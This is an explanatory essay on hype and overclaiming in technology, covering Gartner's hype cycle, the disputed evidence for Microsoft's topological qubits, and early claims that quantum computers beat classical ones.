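# Hype and overclaiming in quantum computing, cryptocurrency and artificial intelligence

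## What hype is, and whether technologies follow the hype cycle

Companies and laboratories usually describe a new technology to the public well before anyone can use it. These announcements attract investors, customers and staff, and often contain claims that the evidence does not yet support. Quantum computing, cryptocurrency and artificial intelligence (AI) have each had years when such claims were common. Some of the promises had a sound basis, but outsiders found it hard to tell at the time which ones did.

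In May 2020 the trade site The Quantum Insider ran an article headlined "Quantum machine learning is the next big thing". In machine learning, programs pick up patterns from data, and the hope was that quantum computers would do this far better than ordinary ones. For *How media hype affects our physics teaching*, Meyer, Passante and colleagues (2023) interviewed six university instructors in the summer of 2021. One, whom they call Carl, refused to teach quantum machine-learning algorithms at all. He said that people had published them for "marketing purposes", that they had no proven speed-up over ordinary machines, and that he left cold fusion and homeopathy out of the course for the same reason. This is one teacher's view, and a harsh one, but in 2020 no quantum computer had yet done a useful machine-learning task better than an ordinary computer could.

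Hype is publicity that raises expectations above what the evidence at the time supports. An overclaim is a specific statement about a result or product that goes beyond what its makers demonstrated. "The next big thing" is hype, but it is too vague to be an overclaim because no test could show it to be false. The claim that quantum computers will let us solve "NP-hard" problems, which Meyer and colleagues complain of hearing far too often, is specific enough to be false. NP-hard problems are a large family that includes many scheduling and routing puzzles, and nobody knows a method for solving them that stays fast as the puzzles grow.

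Löffler, van Veenen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Making Sense of Quantum Technology* that a vague promise such as "faster computation" can interest almost anybody, while a specific one such as simulating nitrogen fixation interests only people who care about fertiliser.

Meyer and colleagues use the word "hype" more loosely, for any optimistic coverage meant to drum up excitement, and they arrange it along a spectrum from sound to absurd. The sound end includes the prediction that Shor's algorithm, a 1994 method for factoring large numbers on a quantum computer, will break the widely used RSA encryption. The idea that quantum computing will revolutionise drug development is in the speculative middle, and the NP-hard claim is at the absurd end. Under the stricter definition, the prediction about RSA is not hype so long as whoever makes it adds that the necessary machine does not exist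 yet.

Löffler and colleagues adopt a distinction between "semantic" hype, which is exaggerated or sensational language, and "discursive" hype, which is a large wave of media coverage. Either can occur without the other, as when newspapers give a soberly described result heavy coverage. Löffler and colleagues call the opposite of hype alarmism, which means exaggerating a technology's risks and uncertainties.

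### From claim to product

Four steps take a technology from announcement to everyday use. First, someone makes a claim about it. Second, someone demonstrates it under stated conditions, in a form that others can check, and whatever the demonstration covers is the technology's demonstrated capability. Third, people with no stake in the claim carry out an independent check by testing it, repeating it or going through the reasoning. Fourth, the technology becomes a useful product, which people choose over what they had before because it does the job better or more cheaply.

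The order can vary. A firm may sell a product for years before any outsider examines it, and a mathematical proof may pass its independent check within days and never lead to a product. For Shor's algorithm, the steps are decades apart. Mathematicians have long accepted that the method works, but running it against the encryption people use would take a quantum computer much larger and more reliable than any that a laboratory has publicly shown. Even a genuine demonstration can mean little if the baseline, the existing method with which the makers compare their new result, is weak.

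### The three technologies

An ordinary computer stores information in bits, each either 0 or 1. A quantum computer uses qubits, which can be in a combination of 0 and 1, and a group of qubits can be in a combination of all the patterns that the same number of bits could hold. Reading the qubits yields only one pattern, so the programmer has to arrange the calculation to make the routes to wrong answers tend to cancel out. Popular accounts often skip this part and describe the machine as trying every answer at once. Edwin, another of the instructors, spent a lot of class time correcting this picture. Researchers know of large gains for only a few kinds of problem. Qubits are also fragile, and their errors are the main engineering obstacle.

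A blockchain is a shared record of transactions kept by many computers without a central owner. The computers group new transactions into blocks, each containing a short digital fingerprint of the previous block. Anyone who altered an old entry would therefore have to redo all the later blocks and get the other computers to accept the result. Bitcoin, which started in 2009, uses a blockchain to record who owns its coins, and other cryptocurrencies work in broadly the same way. The design protects the record against tampering but cannot guarantee that the information entered, such as details about a crate of fruit, was true.

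A large language model is a program that developers train on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next, then train further to answer questions, follow instructions and work through problems step by step. OpenAI's ChatGPT made these models famous in late 2022. They are a form of generative AI, which also includes systems that produce images, sound and video. A language model will attempt almost any request in fluent prose, so its wrong answers look much like its right ones. A single impressive answer is therefore weak evidence of how often the model handles similar requests correctly.

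### Gartner's curve

The best-known account of how hype changes over time comes from Gartner, an American research firm that advises companies on which technologies to buy. Gartner analyst Jackie Fenn introduced the "hype cycle" in 1995 and later described it as "really an observation we were seeing with technology" (quoted in Marketoonist's *metaverse hype cycle*, 2022). Linden and Fenn (2003), in *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles*, credit Howard Fosdick, among others, with noticing earlier that hype comes before maturity. The names of the cycle's phases owe something to Tolkien. Fenn's colleague Mark Raskino told The Irish Times for *Charting innovations' path along the 'Hype Cycle'* that the analyst who chose them had been reading *The Lord of the Rings*.

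The curve has five phases. Put together from the 2003 report and Gartner's current wording, they run like this:

1. Innovation Trigger. A breakthrough, a public demonstration or a press release attracts attention. Usually there are laboratory prototypes and nothing to buy.
2. Peak of Inflated Expectations. Start-ups multiply, and a few success stories circulate along with many failures. Early products are expensive and awkward. In 2002 a Bluetooth headset cost $200, although Linden and Fenn expected the chip inside to end up costing about $5.
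3. Trough of Disillusionment. Trials fail in public, the press loses interest, and suppliers merge or close. The survivors keep improving their products.
4. Slope of Enlightenment. Second- and third-generation products appear and buyers learn what the technology is good for. At the start of this phase often far fewer than 5 per cent of potential users have it.
5. Plateau of Productivity. Mainstream adoption takes off, at around 30 per cent of the intended users.

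The vertical axis is harder to define. Linden and Fenn labelled it "visibility", while Gartner (2025) says that it measures expectations. The two can differ, much as discursive and semantic hype can, since a technology may get a lot of newspaper coverage that is mostly scornful. Each technology also has its own vertical scale. Linden and Fenn note that a specialised networking method at the top of its curve may get less attention than a popular consumer service halfway down its own.

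Gartner's analysts agree among themselves on a technology's position on the curve, based on their assessment of its hype and maturity rather than on a measurement. According to Linden and Fenn, hype weighs more heavily in the early part of the curve, and evidence about performance and adoption weighs more heavily later. The rise to the peak and the rise out of the trough therefore mostly track different things, which makes the second rise look more like a recovery of the first than it may be.

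Gartner's analysts draw on surveys and on conversations with clients and technology suppliers, who have an interest in the result. Gartner describes its research as independent, and states in its small print that its publications consist of opinions, which readers should not take as statements of fact. Lee Rainie, who directed technology research at the Pew Research Center, conceded that the curve does not rest specifically on data but said that the analysts' judgement often agrees with that of other elite observers. That agreement is some evidence for their judgement, though it may arise partly because well-informed people tend to read the same press.

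### Where Gartner has put the three technologies

Quantum computing has barely moved along the curve for most of the curve's history, and the expected wait for it hardly shortened over two decades. The investor Michael Mullany, quoted in Boing Boing's *Why tech predictors are so terrible at the job* (2017), observed that people thought it was more than a decade away in 2000 and that it probably still was. Linden and Fenn used it in 2003 as an example of a technology held back by the need for advances in basic science. Meyer and colleagues record that Gartner placed it near the bottom of the Trigger phase in 2011, and SmartData Collective found it still in that phase the next year. By 2021 it had reached the Peak on Gartner's chart for computing infrastructure, with the Plateau at least ten years away.

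The Register (2014) reported that Gartner's chart for that year showed cryptocurrencies heading into the Trough. Most of the excitement came later, including the 2017 boom in token sales, in which projects raised money by selling newly created digital tokens to the public. Gartner gave blockchain its own hype cycle in 2019.

Generative AI went through the early phases much faster. It had already appeared in a Gartner report in 2020, according to *Generative AI is getting kicked off its pedestal* (Goldman, 2024). Gartner placed it at the Peak in 2023, according to *We analyzed 4 years of Gartner’s AI hype*, by the software firm Pragmatic Coders, and had moved it into the Trough by 2025. BigDATAwire (2025) attributes that last move more to the buyers than to the models. Only 43 per cent of organisations told Gartner that their data was ready for AI, and fewer than half had formal policies for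 tracking how staff used it.

Gartner reserves the full charts for paying clients. In its public account of the 2026 edition for AI, dated 1 October, Gartner (2026) gives no position for generative AI, but says that worries about it have shifted from what the models can do to how reliable the applications are and whether they pay. It reports that 17 per cent of organisations had deployed AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence, while more than 60 per cent expected to within two years. Gartner also expects companies to cancel over 40 per cent of their agent projects by the end of 2027. All of this concerns demand, cost and management. A position on the chart does not measure what a technology has been shown to do, so placement in the "Trough of Disillusionment" would not mean that the models had stopped improving.

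### Do technologies follow it?

If technologies really followed the curve, most of those Gartner has charted should have done so. Several people have checked this against Gartner's own records. Ozgur Dedehayir and Martin Steinert, who reviewed the model in *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* in 2016, looked there for evidence of hype cycles and found inconsistencies instead. They thought that peaks, disappointments and recoveries were worth studying, but that researchers could use existing models of how technologies age rather than Gartner's curve.

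Mullany examined all seventeen of Gartner's charts for emerging technologies from 2000 to 2016 and concluded that "the median technology doesn't obey the Hype Cycle" (quoted in Velcro City's *Hype cycles, heroic journeys and the wizards of innovation*). In 2024, The Economist's *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* extended his work with more Gartner data and its own calculations. It found that perhaps a fifth of the technologies it traced went from innovation through excitement and despondency to widespread use, and estimated that six in ten of those that fell into the Trough never rose again.

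These are rough figures. The article does not say how many technologies it followed, or how long one had to stay in the Trough before the journalists counted it as a failure. It also quotes Ethan Mollick of the University of Pennsylvania, who calls the underlying material "vibe-based data". Cloud computing shows how much the classification depends on who is judging. The Economist says it rose in a nearly straight line, without euphoria or a bust, but The Register's report on the 2014 chart says Gartner placed it in the Trough. The two accounts are unlikely to both be right about the same ten years, and a count based on Gartner's placements would carry over any errors in them. Still, a fifth is so far below "most" that correcting moderate errors would not show that technologies generally follow the curve.

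Linden and Fenn expected most technologies to "inevitably" go through overenthusiasm and disillusionment, but they also described several exceptions. Text messaging skipped the Peak and the Trough. "Phoenix" technologies, including AI, repeatedly move between enthusiasm and disappointment. "Ghosts" work but find too few buyers, and other technologies become extinct when a competitor overtakes them. Each category is sensible, but together they fit almost any history, so very little could count against the model. An analyst also usually learns which category applies only afterwards. In 2003, for example, video on demand was listed as a ghost, but it is now an ordinary way to watch television.

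Mullany argues that the hype cycle curve seems right because of how people remember technologies. They recall that many of the technologies they use today went through a period of hype and then a slump, and conclude that slumps lead to success. They don't think of the technologies that went through the same hype and slump and then disappeared, because nobody uses them. This is survivorship bias, the mistake of drawing a general lesson from a sample that leaves out the failures. For example, railways are the standard example of a completed hype cycle, while people mention Web3, a proposed rebuilding of the internet around blockchains, less often.

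The same bias lets promoters of a failing technology use the curve as an excuse. They can point to the Trough and say that the Slope comes next, as advocates of Bitcoin and blockchain have often done. But technologies in the Trough look alike whether or not they will recover, and The Economist estimates that most never do. Disappointment is therefore no evidence of future success. Working uses that people keep paying for, the last of the four steps, would be better evidence. Gartner has not always made the possibility of failure clear. Its page for the 2025 edition on emerging technologies describes a life cycle that leads "eventually" to the true understanding and application of the technology, and doesn't allow for failure. But its 2012 chart had a label for technologies that would be obsolete before the Plateau, and Gartner now says that some "fall off along the way".

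The failure rate can also mislead people into dismissing a technology that will recover. The Economist's article ended by suggesting "easy come, easy go" as a better guide to AI's future than the hype cycle. But if six in ten technologies do not come back, four in ten do, and the count can't be used to predict which ones. Two years later, Gartner reported strong investment in AI and accelerating adoption of agents, but uneven returns.

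Gartner's best argument for the curve does not require every technology to follow it. Linden and Fenn wrote for managers who had to decide when to buy, and advised them not to adopt a technology because everyone is talking about it, or dismiss one because it has disappointed. A company that takes risks readily might move before the Trough if the technology matters to its strategy, while a cautious one could wait while others make the early mistakes. They thought the curve was most useful for explaining to colleagues why a firm's planners were recommending the opposite of what the press was saying. For ranking investments, they recommended other tools. The curve holds up fairly well against the tests as a reminder that enthusiasm and disappointment both overshoot, but it cannot forecast what will happen to any one technology.

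### Promises that help to make a technology

The curve presents a technology as maturing on its own while the public watches with varying excitement. Sociologists of expectations doubt this separation. Harro van Lente and Arie Rip in the 1990s, and Mads Borup and colleagues in a 2006 overview of the field, argued that promises help create a technology. A researcher or firm says that something will soon be possible. Funders set money aside for it, students and engineers move into the field, and rival firms join for fear of being left out. The promise then becomes a set of targets that people who have accepted money must try to meet. Drawing on this work, Löffler and colleagues write that exaggerated expectations can bring in funding, which tempts both scientists and companies, and can also shape the direction of research.

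Hype can draw people into a field. Meyer and colleagues interviewed six instructors about teaching and never mentioned the media, yet all six brought up hype and said that popular coverage was a large part of why students chose their courses. The sample is small, but some of those students might one day build quantum computers. Fear can also attract money. Löffler and colleagues cite a suggestion that alarm about quantum code-breaking could steer funding towards new forms of encryption designed to resist it, and such encryption would be built whether or not the alarm was proportionate.

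Railways fit this account better than they fit the curve. Investors in nineteenth-century Britain, including Charles Darwin, bought railway shares hoping for healthy returns, and the market crashed. The companies kept the capital they had raised during the mania and used it to build the track. Similarly, telecoms firms had laid billions of dollars' worth of fibre-optic cable by the time the internet boom collapsed in 2000. In both cases, less infrastructure would have been built without the shareholders' mistaken expectations.

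Hype can attract money and talent, but these cannot make a device work if physics rules it out, and whatever goes to a fashionable project is unavailable to a duller one that might have done better. Carbon nanotubes and home 3D printers also attracted enthusiasm, but fell short of what was promised. The theory that expectations can be self-fulfilling is therefore, like the hype curve, poor at predicting which promises will be kept. It also makes announcements harder to judge, because a claim that is false when made can help to make itself true later. The date of a claim therefore matters. If a company says in March that its machine can do something that the machine first manages in November, the March statement was an overclaim, even though the November result is real.

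## Microsoft's topological qubit

Microsoft has spent more than a decade trying to build topological qubits, which are designed to make few errors. Most other companies that build quantum computers expect their qubits to make frequent errors, and plan to compensate by spreading the information in one reliable qubit over many unreliable ones. In February 2025 Microsoft announced that it had put eight topological qubits on a chip. Several physicists who study the same materials think it has yet to make one, and some of the evidence that might settle the question is confidential.

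### How the qubit is supposed to work

In a superconductor, electrons move in pairs, and an unpaired electron needs extra energy. Physicists call the minimum extra energy the gap. In 2010 theorists suggested laying a superconductor along a very thin semiconductor wire, cooling both to near absolute zero and applying a magnetic field. At the right settings, adding one electron to the wire should take no extra energy, and that electron's state should divide into two halves, one at each end. Each half is called a Majorana zero mode, or Majorana quasiparticle, after the physicist Ettore Majorana. A quasiparticle is a pattern in the collective behaviour of many electrons that acts like a single particle.

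Such a wire has two states of equal energy, one with an even number of electrons and one with an odd number. Whether the number is even or odd is called the wire's parity, and it can represent 0 or 1. Neither end of the wire carries the parity on its own, so a small disturbance at one end affects both states in the same way and cannot change one into the other. Physicists call a wire in this condition topological.

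Microsoft's qubit, the tetron, consists of two such wires joined by a superconducting bridge to form an H, with a Majorana mode at each of the four tips. If the total number of electrons stays even, the wires must hold either two even numbers of electrons, which can represent 0, or two odd numbers, which can represent 1. A "Z" measurement reads the parity of one wire, and an "X" measurement reads the parity of two modes on different wires. Engineers need the X measurement to work with combinations of 0 and 1, so a device that can perform only Z measurements might be no better than an ordinary bit.

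Two things can still spoil the qubit. A stray electron can enter a wire and flip its parity, or the modes at opposite ends can overlap, which gives even and odd slightly different energies. Aghaee, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *20 Second Parity Lifetime in an InAs-Pb Tetron Device*, Microsoft's latest technical paper, give the size of this energy difference as roughly

E ≈ Δ × e^(−L/ξ)

where Δ is the gap in the topological state, L is the length of the wire and ξ is the distance over which a mode fades away. If the wire is five times as long as ξ, the difference is about 0.7 per cent of the gap. At ten times, it is about 0.005 per cent. This exponential fall is the main attraction of the approach, since modest improvements in materials should remove most of the remaining errors.

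Impurities and uneven voltages can trap an electron near the end of a wire in an ordinary state, called an Andreev bound state, that also has almost zero energy. Experimenters need a measurement that distinguishes this state from a Majorana mode. The preferred early test was to send a small current into one end of the wire. A Majorana mode should produce a peak in conductance at zero voltage, with a height of exactly 2e²/h, where e is the electron's charge and h is Planck's constant. The height should stay the same when experimenters slightly change the magnetic field, the density of electrons in the wire or the strength of the contact. An impurity can produce the right height by chance, but is much less likely to keep it through all three changes. Moving Majorana modes around one another and observing the predicted effect would be more convincing, but is much harder.

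### The 2018 paper and its omitted data

Leo Kouwenhoven's Microsoft-backed group at Delft University of Technology reported zero-voltage conductance peaks in 2012, but they were far below 2e²/h. *Quantized Majorana conductance* (Zhang, Liu et al., 2018), published in Nature in April, reported peaks that reached that value. The researchers had made more than 60 devices, measured 11 extensively and found two that behaved roughly as they had hoped.

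Other physicists asked to see the rest of the measurements. Frolov, at the University of Pittsburgh, and Mourik, at the Jülich research centre in Germany, pointed out that the team had left out 19 other data sets from the device shown in the paper's first figure. Nature attached an *Editorial Expression of Concern* (2020) to the paper that May, and Delft asked four outside physicists to examine the full data.

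In *Nature paper “Quantized Majorana conductance”*, Brouwer, Ensslin and colleagues describe a pattern in what the team had left out. Most peaks in the full data reached between 0.8 and 1.3 times the target value. Five sets of measurements from the same period hit the target, and the team published the only one in which the conductance dipped and then returned, which made a peak look like a plateau. The return was probably caused by a charge jump, in which a trapped charge near the wire moves and abruptly resets the device. The original paper's corresponding author agreed with this reading. Another published graph stopped just where the conductance crossed the target, but in the omitted part the conductance kept rising, to 1.7 times the target.

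The team's search method made this kind of mistake likely. They adjusted the voltages until the conductance was close to 2e²/h and then looked for flat stretches nearby, so any plateau they found was bound to be at about the right height. They later discovered that they had miscalibrated their conductance measurements and that their best plateau was really at 1.1 times the target, a value with no significance in the theory.

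Brouwer and colleagues saw no evidence of fabrication or intent to mislead, and thought the devices were an important advance. They said the team had "fooled themselves". The authors retracted the paper on 8 March 2021, the day the report became public, according to QuTech, the Delft institute where several of them worked. The retraction came nearly three years after publication.

A 2017 Nature paper on growing networks of nanowires was also retracted by its authors, in 2022. "Ballistic Majorana nanowire devices", from 2018, was corrected in 2024, but Frolov and Mourik (2024), in *Comment on “Ballistic Majorana Nanowire Devices” by Gül et al*, replied that the correction missed their main objection, which was that the fuller data showed plenty of the disorder the paper had ruled out. A 2017 paper in Nature Communications, on "ballistic superconductivity" in similar wires, received an *Editorial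 Expression of Concern* (2025). These problems show that experts can mistake impurities for Majorana modes, though not that the modes are absent from every such wire. Kouwenhoven (2024), the leader of the Delft group, came to agree that such mistakes happen, writing in *Perspective on Majorana bound-states in hybrid superconductor-semiconductor nanowires* that signatures such as the zero-voltage peaks had turned out to be false positives.

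### The topological gap protocol

In March 2021, the month of the retraction, Microsoft's researchers proposed a test meant to take human judgement out of the search. The test, called the topological gap protocol, is software that analyses measurements from a wire and returns a pass or a fail. Experimenters first do a coarse scan across magnetic fields and voltages to find settings at which both ends of the wire show a zero-voltage peak. They then do a finer scan around those settings, which takes about a day. In this second scan they also measure how well current crosses from one end of the wire to the other, because a wire entering the topological state should lose its gap and then regain it. Real measurements never fall neatly to zero, so the software treats the conductance between the two ends as zero when it is below 5 per cent of the highest value in the data.

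Microsoft reported in 2023 that several of its wires had passed. Aghaee, Alam and colleagues (2025), in *Response to recent comments on Phys. Rev. B 107, 245423 (2023)*, put the probability that a pass is wrong below 8 per cent. They estimated this from simulated wires, for which they could calculate the right answer. The simulations originally gave no false passes, and 8 per cent is the statistical upper limit for a sample of that size. The estimate applies to real wires only if the simulations resemble them closely, as Microsoft's researchers stated in the 2023 paper.

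### Majorana 1

On 19 February 2025 Microsoft announced Majorana 1. According to PostQuantum, a trade site, Microsoft's press release claimed it was the first quantum processor with a topological core, carrying eight topological qubits on a chip designed to hold a million. The same day, Nature published a paper by the company's researchers, *Interferometric single-shot parity measurement in InAs–Al hybrid devices* (2025). They had connected a wire to quantum dots, tiny traps for electrons, and used the dots to read the wire's parity in a single measurement. They presented the device as suitable for future tests of Majorana modes, and wrote that their measurements "do not, by themselves, determine" whether the states they had detected were topological, in a passage quoted by nLab, an online physics and mathematics reference.

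Nature's editors were blunter in a note they added to the file of referees' reports, which said that the results "do not represent evidence for the presence of Majorana zero modes" in the devices. They said they were publishing the work for a design that "might enable fusion experiments using future Majorana zero modes". Fusion means bringing two modes together and measuring their joint parity. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson added the note to his *FAQ on Microsoft's topological qubit thing* after readers pointed it out. He concluded that Microsoft was unambiguously claiming a topological qubit and that peer review had not yet accepted the claim. One outside expert told the Science Media Centre, which collects scientists' comments for journalists, that the company had built "roughly one half of one qubit". This is about right for one working wire of a two-wire device, if the wire is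 topological.

The paper had been public in draft since January 2024, so Microsoft may well have known more by the time of the press release. But readers could check only what the company had published, and by that standard "eight topological qubits" was an overclaim. Five months later, Microsoft took a step towards the missing half by publishing measurements from a tetron, which showed a short parity lifetime for the X measurement and a long one for the Z measurement. However, The Quantum Insider's *Microsoft Shows Distinct Parity Lifetimes in Topological Qubit Prototype* (2025) reported that the researchers acknowledged some non-topological systems could produce similar results.

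### Majorana 2

Microsoft announced its next chip, Majorana 2, on 2 June 2026, having replaced the aluminium superconductor with lead. Chetan Nayak, who runs the company's quantum hardware work, wrote in *The Majorana 2 quantum processor* that the new chip's qubits were "1,000x more reliable" than those of Majorana 1, with an average lifetime of 20 seconds and occasional lifetimes of over a minute. The company had halved its timetable and now expected to have a scalable quantum computer by 2029. Howlett (2026), in *Microsoft announces an upgrade to its quantum chip*, reported that outside experts thought the technology had never worked.

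The thousandfold improvement reported in the technical paper, a preprint, applies only to the qubit's Z lifetime. Aghaee and colleagues built an array of four tetrons and measured the parity of one wire in one of them. From 324 intervals between parity flips, they calculated a typical Z lifetime of 22 seconds, compared with 1 to 12 milliseconds in the aluminium devices. They left measuring the X lifetime for future work, but estimated that it could be more than ten times longer than before. In the 2025 tetron, the X lifetime was much shorter than the Z lifetime, and a qubit fails if either kind of error occurs, so a longer Z lifetime alone would make the qubit only slightly more reliable.

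The announcement and the preprint also differ on why the lifetime grew. Nayak credits the topological gap, which more than doubled from about 30 to 70 micro-electronvolts. In the preprint, the researchers attribute the longer lifetime to lead itself. Breaking up an electron pair takes over four times as much energy in lead as in aluminium, so fewer stray electrons are around to flip the parity. This should help an ordinary Andreev state about as much as a Majorana mode. The 22-second lifetime is impressive engineering, but it is little evidence of whether the wire is topological.

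The preprint contains better evidence on that question. In a test wire, zero-voltage peaks persisted at both ends over a magnetic field range of more than half a tesla, while the gap closed and reopened. In the tetron, the energy difference between even and odd states was too small to resolve over a range of settings. Majorana modes would be expected to produce these results, but disorder has produced some of the same signs before. The researchers used the topological gap protocol to identify the topological region in the test wire.

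### Legg's critique

On 24 June, three weeks after the launch, Nature published a peer-reviewed critique by Henry Legg, a physicist at the University of St Andrews, together with a reply from Microsoft. Howlett (2026), in *Top quantum computer expert claims Microsoft’s ‘topological qubit’ doesn’t hold up*, mistakenly described the critique's target as a Nature paper from earlier that month. The June paper was the Majorana 2 preprint, which had not appeared in Nature. Legg's critique concerns the paper of February 2025, which is named in the title of the draft he posted that March, *Comment on “Interferometric single-shot parity measurement in InAs–Al hybrid devices”* (Legg, 2025). Legg argued there that a parity reading makes sense only if the wire has a gap, and that the protocol could classify the regions where Microsoft took its readings either as having a gap or as lacking one.

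Legg (2025) gives his clearest example in *Comment on "InAs-Al hybrid devices passing the topological gap protocol"*, a companion piece about the 2023 results. He ran Microsoft's code on Microsoft's data, both of which the company had released. One wire, Device B, passes when the data cover magnetic fields from 1.4 to 2.8 tesla, with a topological region at about 2 tesla. The same wire fails when the data cover only 1.8 to 2.8 tesla, although that range still includes the region at 2 tesla. This happens because removing part of the data can remove the highest conductance, which lowers the 5 per cent cut-off. Faint signals that previously counted as zero then no longer do. Whether a wire is topological should not depend on how much of the surrounding data an analyst includes. In the 2023 paper the range of magnetic fields differed by up to a factor of five between measurements, and Legg found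 no adequate explanation of how the researchers had chosen it.

He also complained that Microsoft had used slightly different versions of the software for real and simulated wires, and that it had loosened its definition of "topological". The definition depends on a number that runs from −1 for a clearly topological wire to +1 for an ordinary one. The original protocol required a value below −0.9. The 2023 version accepted any value below zero, and a single such point was enough for a whole region to count as correctly identified.

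Flexibility of this kind is dangerous because repeating a test at different settings makes a false pass more likely, even if nobody changes the test or fakes a measurement. Suppose a wire with no Majorana modes has a 5 per cent chance of passing at any one choice of settings. After ten independent tries, its chance of passing at least once is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40 per cent. This rises to 64 per cent after twenty tries and 95 per cent after sixty. If 20 of 100 wires are topological, and the test passes a topological wire 80 per cent of the time, then with one try each, about 16 topological wires and 4 others will pass, so a fifth of the passes are wrong. With ten tries each, and any pass accepted, all 20 topological wires will almost certainly pass, but so will about 32 of the others, so more than six in ten passes are wrong.

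These numbers are invented, and they exaggerate the problem because overlapping slices of the same data are not independent tries, so false passes would accumulate more slowly. Legg has shown that the choice of settings can decide the result, but not that Microsoft went through many settings and kept the ones that passed. He has also asked whether the company has other data sets that it did not report, which was a reasonable question after the 2018 paper.

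### Microsoft's defence

According to Howlett, Microsoft replied in Nature that its measurements justify the claim to a topological qubit. Aghaee and colleagues had set out the company's case at greater length in April 2025, when they answered Legg's two drafts point by point. They wrote that he had misunderstood the purpose of the protocol, which is to help engineers find promising settings among a huge number of possibilities before they make the measurements that matter. They argued that any test that turns continuous data into a yes or a no will give changed results for some borderline cases. In their view, the protocol should be judged by how often a pass is wrong, and Legg had given no evidence that their estimate of that rate was too low.

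Microsoft's researchers said they had based the range for each fine scan on the results of the coarse one, with allowances for drift and time, and had not picked it to get a pass. When they ran the simulations again with the settings used for real wires, they got one false pass in roughly 700. When they cut half a tesla from the simulated data, more than 80 per cent of the regions survived. They accepted that the published 2025 data contained a software bug, which Legg had spotted, but found that correcting it changed little. They also rejected the claim that the gap was missing, arguing that the parity signal was too strong to have come from a wire without one.

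Much of this is persuasive as a defence of a tuning tool. If the protocol occasionally sends an engineer to a bad setting, the engineer wastes a few days. But Microsoft had also written in 2023 that wires which passed had a "high probability" of being topological, which is a claim about physics. That claim depends on simulations that may leave out whatever causes misleading results in real wires. The robustness figures also come from simulations, whereas Device B is a real wire.

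Aghaee and colleagues also objected that Legg had never disputed the Nature paper's main claim, that they had seen a signal they interpreted as parity switching. That is fair, but this claim is much smaller than the one in the press release, and defending it provides no support for the eight qubits. Frolov, who took no part in the exchange, told Howlett that the paper had "no scientific value" and probably needed to be retracted. This seems too harsh. A method for reading parity quickly could be useful even if the state in the wire turns out to be ordinary, and the researchers had said in print that they could not rule that out.

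### DARPA's evaluation

Nayak's strongest argument is that independent experts have seen more of Microsoft's results than the critics have. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, runs the Quantum Benchmarking Initiative to find out whether anyone can build, by 2033, a quantum computer whose results are worth more than it costs. Nayak said in a statement to Howlett that DARPA moved Microsoft into the final phase after the agency's experts evaluated public and proprietary results.

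According to Nayak, Microsoft entered through a smaller programme that is now part of the initiative. DARPA first judged whether the company could plausibly build a useful machine in a reasonable time, then examined its designs and engineering plan. In the final phase, which only two companies in the smaller programme reached, Microsoft intends to build a prototype that can correct its own errors. The reviewers have included specialists from the Air Force Research Laboratory, Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory and national laboratories such as Los Alamos and Oak Ridge, who have no obvious reason to favour Microsoft.

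DARPA's decision deserves some weight, because its expert reviewers would probably have noticed if the unpublished data had plainly shown that the wires were ordinary. But DARPA was deciding whether the plan was good enough to pursue, and reviewers could support it while doubting that its central component exists. The decision also came before Majorana 2, so it is not evidence for the 20-second lifetimes. Outsiders cannot see the proprietary results or the reviewers' reasoning, so they cannot tell whether the reviewers were convinced that the Majorana modes exist or merely thought the plan worth the risk.

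DARPA will soon be in a better position to judge. Udinmwen (2026), in *DARPA is about to get close to Microsoft's biggest quantum gamble yet*, reported in September that Microsoft was opening a research centre in Maryland where the agency would have on-site access to the company's latest hardware. Savenko (2026), in the Russian-language *Microsoft заявила о квантовом прорыве*, reported that DARPA's evaluation was still going on at the end of November, with no final results.

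## Claims that quantum computers beat ordinary ones

Microsoft and its critics disagree about whether its qubits exist. Google's and IBM's qubits clearly exist, and the dispute is over whether their machines can do anything an ordinary computer can't. Quantum advantage, also called quantum supremacy, means that a quantum computer does a task no ordinary computer can do in reasonable time. A company can show that its quantum computer does the task by running it, but it has to estimate how long the best method on an ordinary computer would take, and someone may later find a better method.

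### Random circuit sampling

Most of the best-known claims are based on a task called random circuit sampling. All the qubits start at 0. The machine then applies a long series of randomly chosen operations, called gates. Some gates change one qubit, and others link two neighbours. Reading the qubits at the end gives a string of 0s and 1s. The experimenters run the same circuit up to millions of times. Some strings turn up more often than others because the routes leading to them reinforce each other. An ordinary computer matches the quantum one if it produces strings with the same uneven probabilities.

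The usual score for a set of strings is

F = 2ⁿ × (average p) − 1

where n is the number of qubits and p is the probability that a perfect machine would give a particular string. Random guessing scores about 0 and a perfect machine about 1. If the errors are pure noise, a score of 0.5 means that roughly half the strings are as good as a perfect machine's. But working out p means simulating the circuit on an ordinary computer. As Qiu, Qing and colleagues (2026) point out in *Classical sampling of verifiable graph-state quantum advantage experiments*, a circuit that is too hard to simulate is therefore too hard to check. Experimenters usually score easier circuits and extrapolate.

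The strings produced by a sampling experiment have no known practical use. Physicists chose the task because it is hard for ordinary computers and just about possible for early quantum ones. *A blueprint for demonstrating quantum supremacy with superconducting qubits* (2017) explains that every state of the quantum system matters equally, so a programmer simulating it can't save time by ignoring most of them. A useful method such as Shor's algorithm needs billions of operations with almost no errors, whereas a sampling experiment can succeed on a machine that is wrong on nearly every run. Sampling is a sensible test of hardware, but a speed-up on it doesn't indicate how well the machine would do on a customer's problem.

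### Google's 10,000 years

In October 2019 Google published *Quantum supremacy using a programmable superconducting processor* in Nature. Its 53-qubit Sycamore chip had produced a million strings in about 200 seconds. The researchers wrote that their benchmarks "currently indicate" that a leading supercomputer would need about 10,000 years. In its announcement, which had the same title, Google left out this qualification and said that they had "determined" the figure. According to *Superconducting Quantum Computing* (2020), the predicted fidelity of the circuit was 0.2 per cent, so only about one string in 500 was better than noise.

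Google's paper leaked a month early, and IBM responded two days before its publication. Hackett (2019), in *IBM Disputes Google's Leaked 'Quantum Supremacy' Claim*, quoted the company as saying that "the goal has not been met". Simulating 53 qubits in full means storing 2⁵³ numbers, about nine quadrillion, which was more than any supercomputer's working memory could hold. Google had assumed a slower method that avoids storing them all. Pednault, Gunnels and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Secondary Storage to Simulate Deep 54-qubit Sycamore Circuits*, proposed storing them on the hard disks of Summit, then the world's fastest supercomputer, and estimated that the simulation would take two and a half days. They never ran it, but its result would have been far more accurate than that of Google's Sycamore processor.

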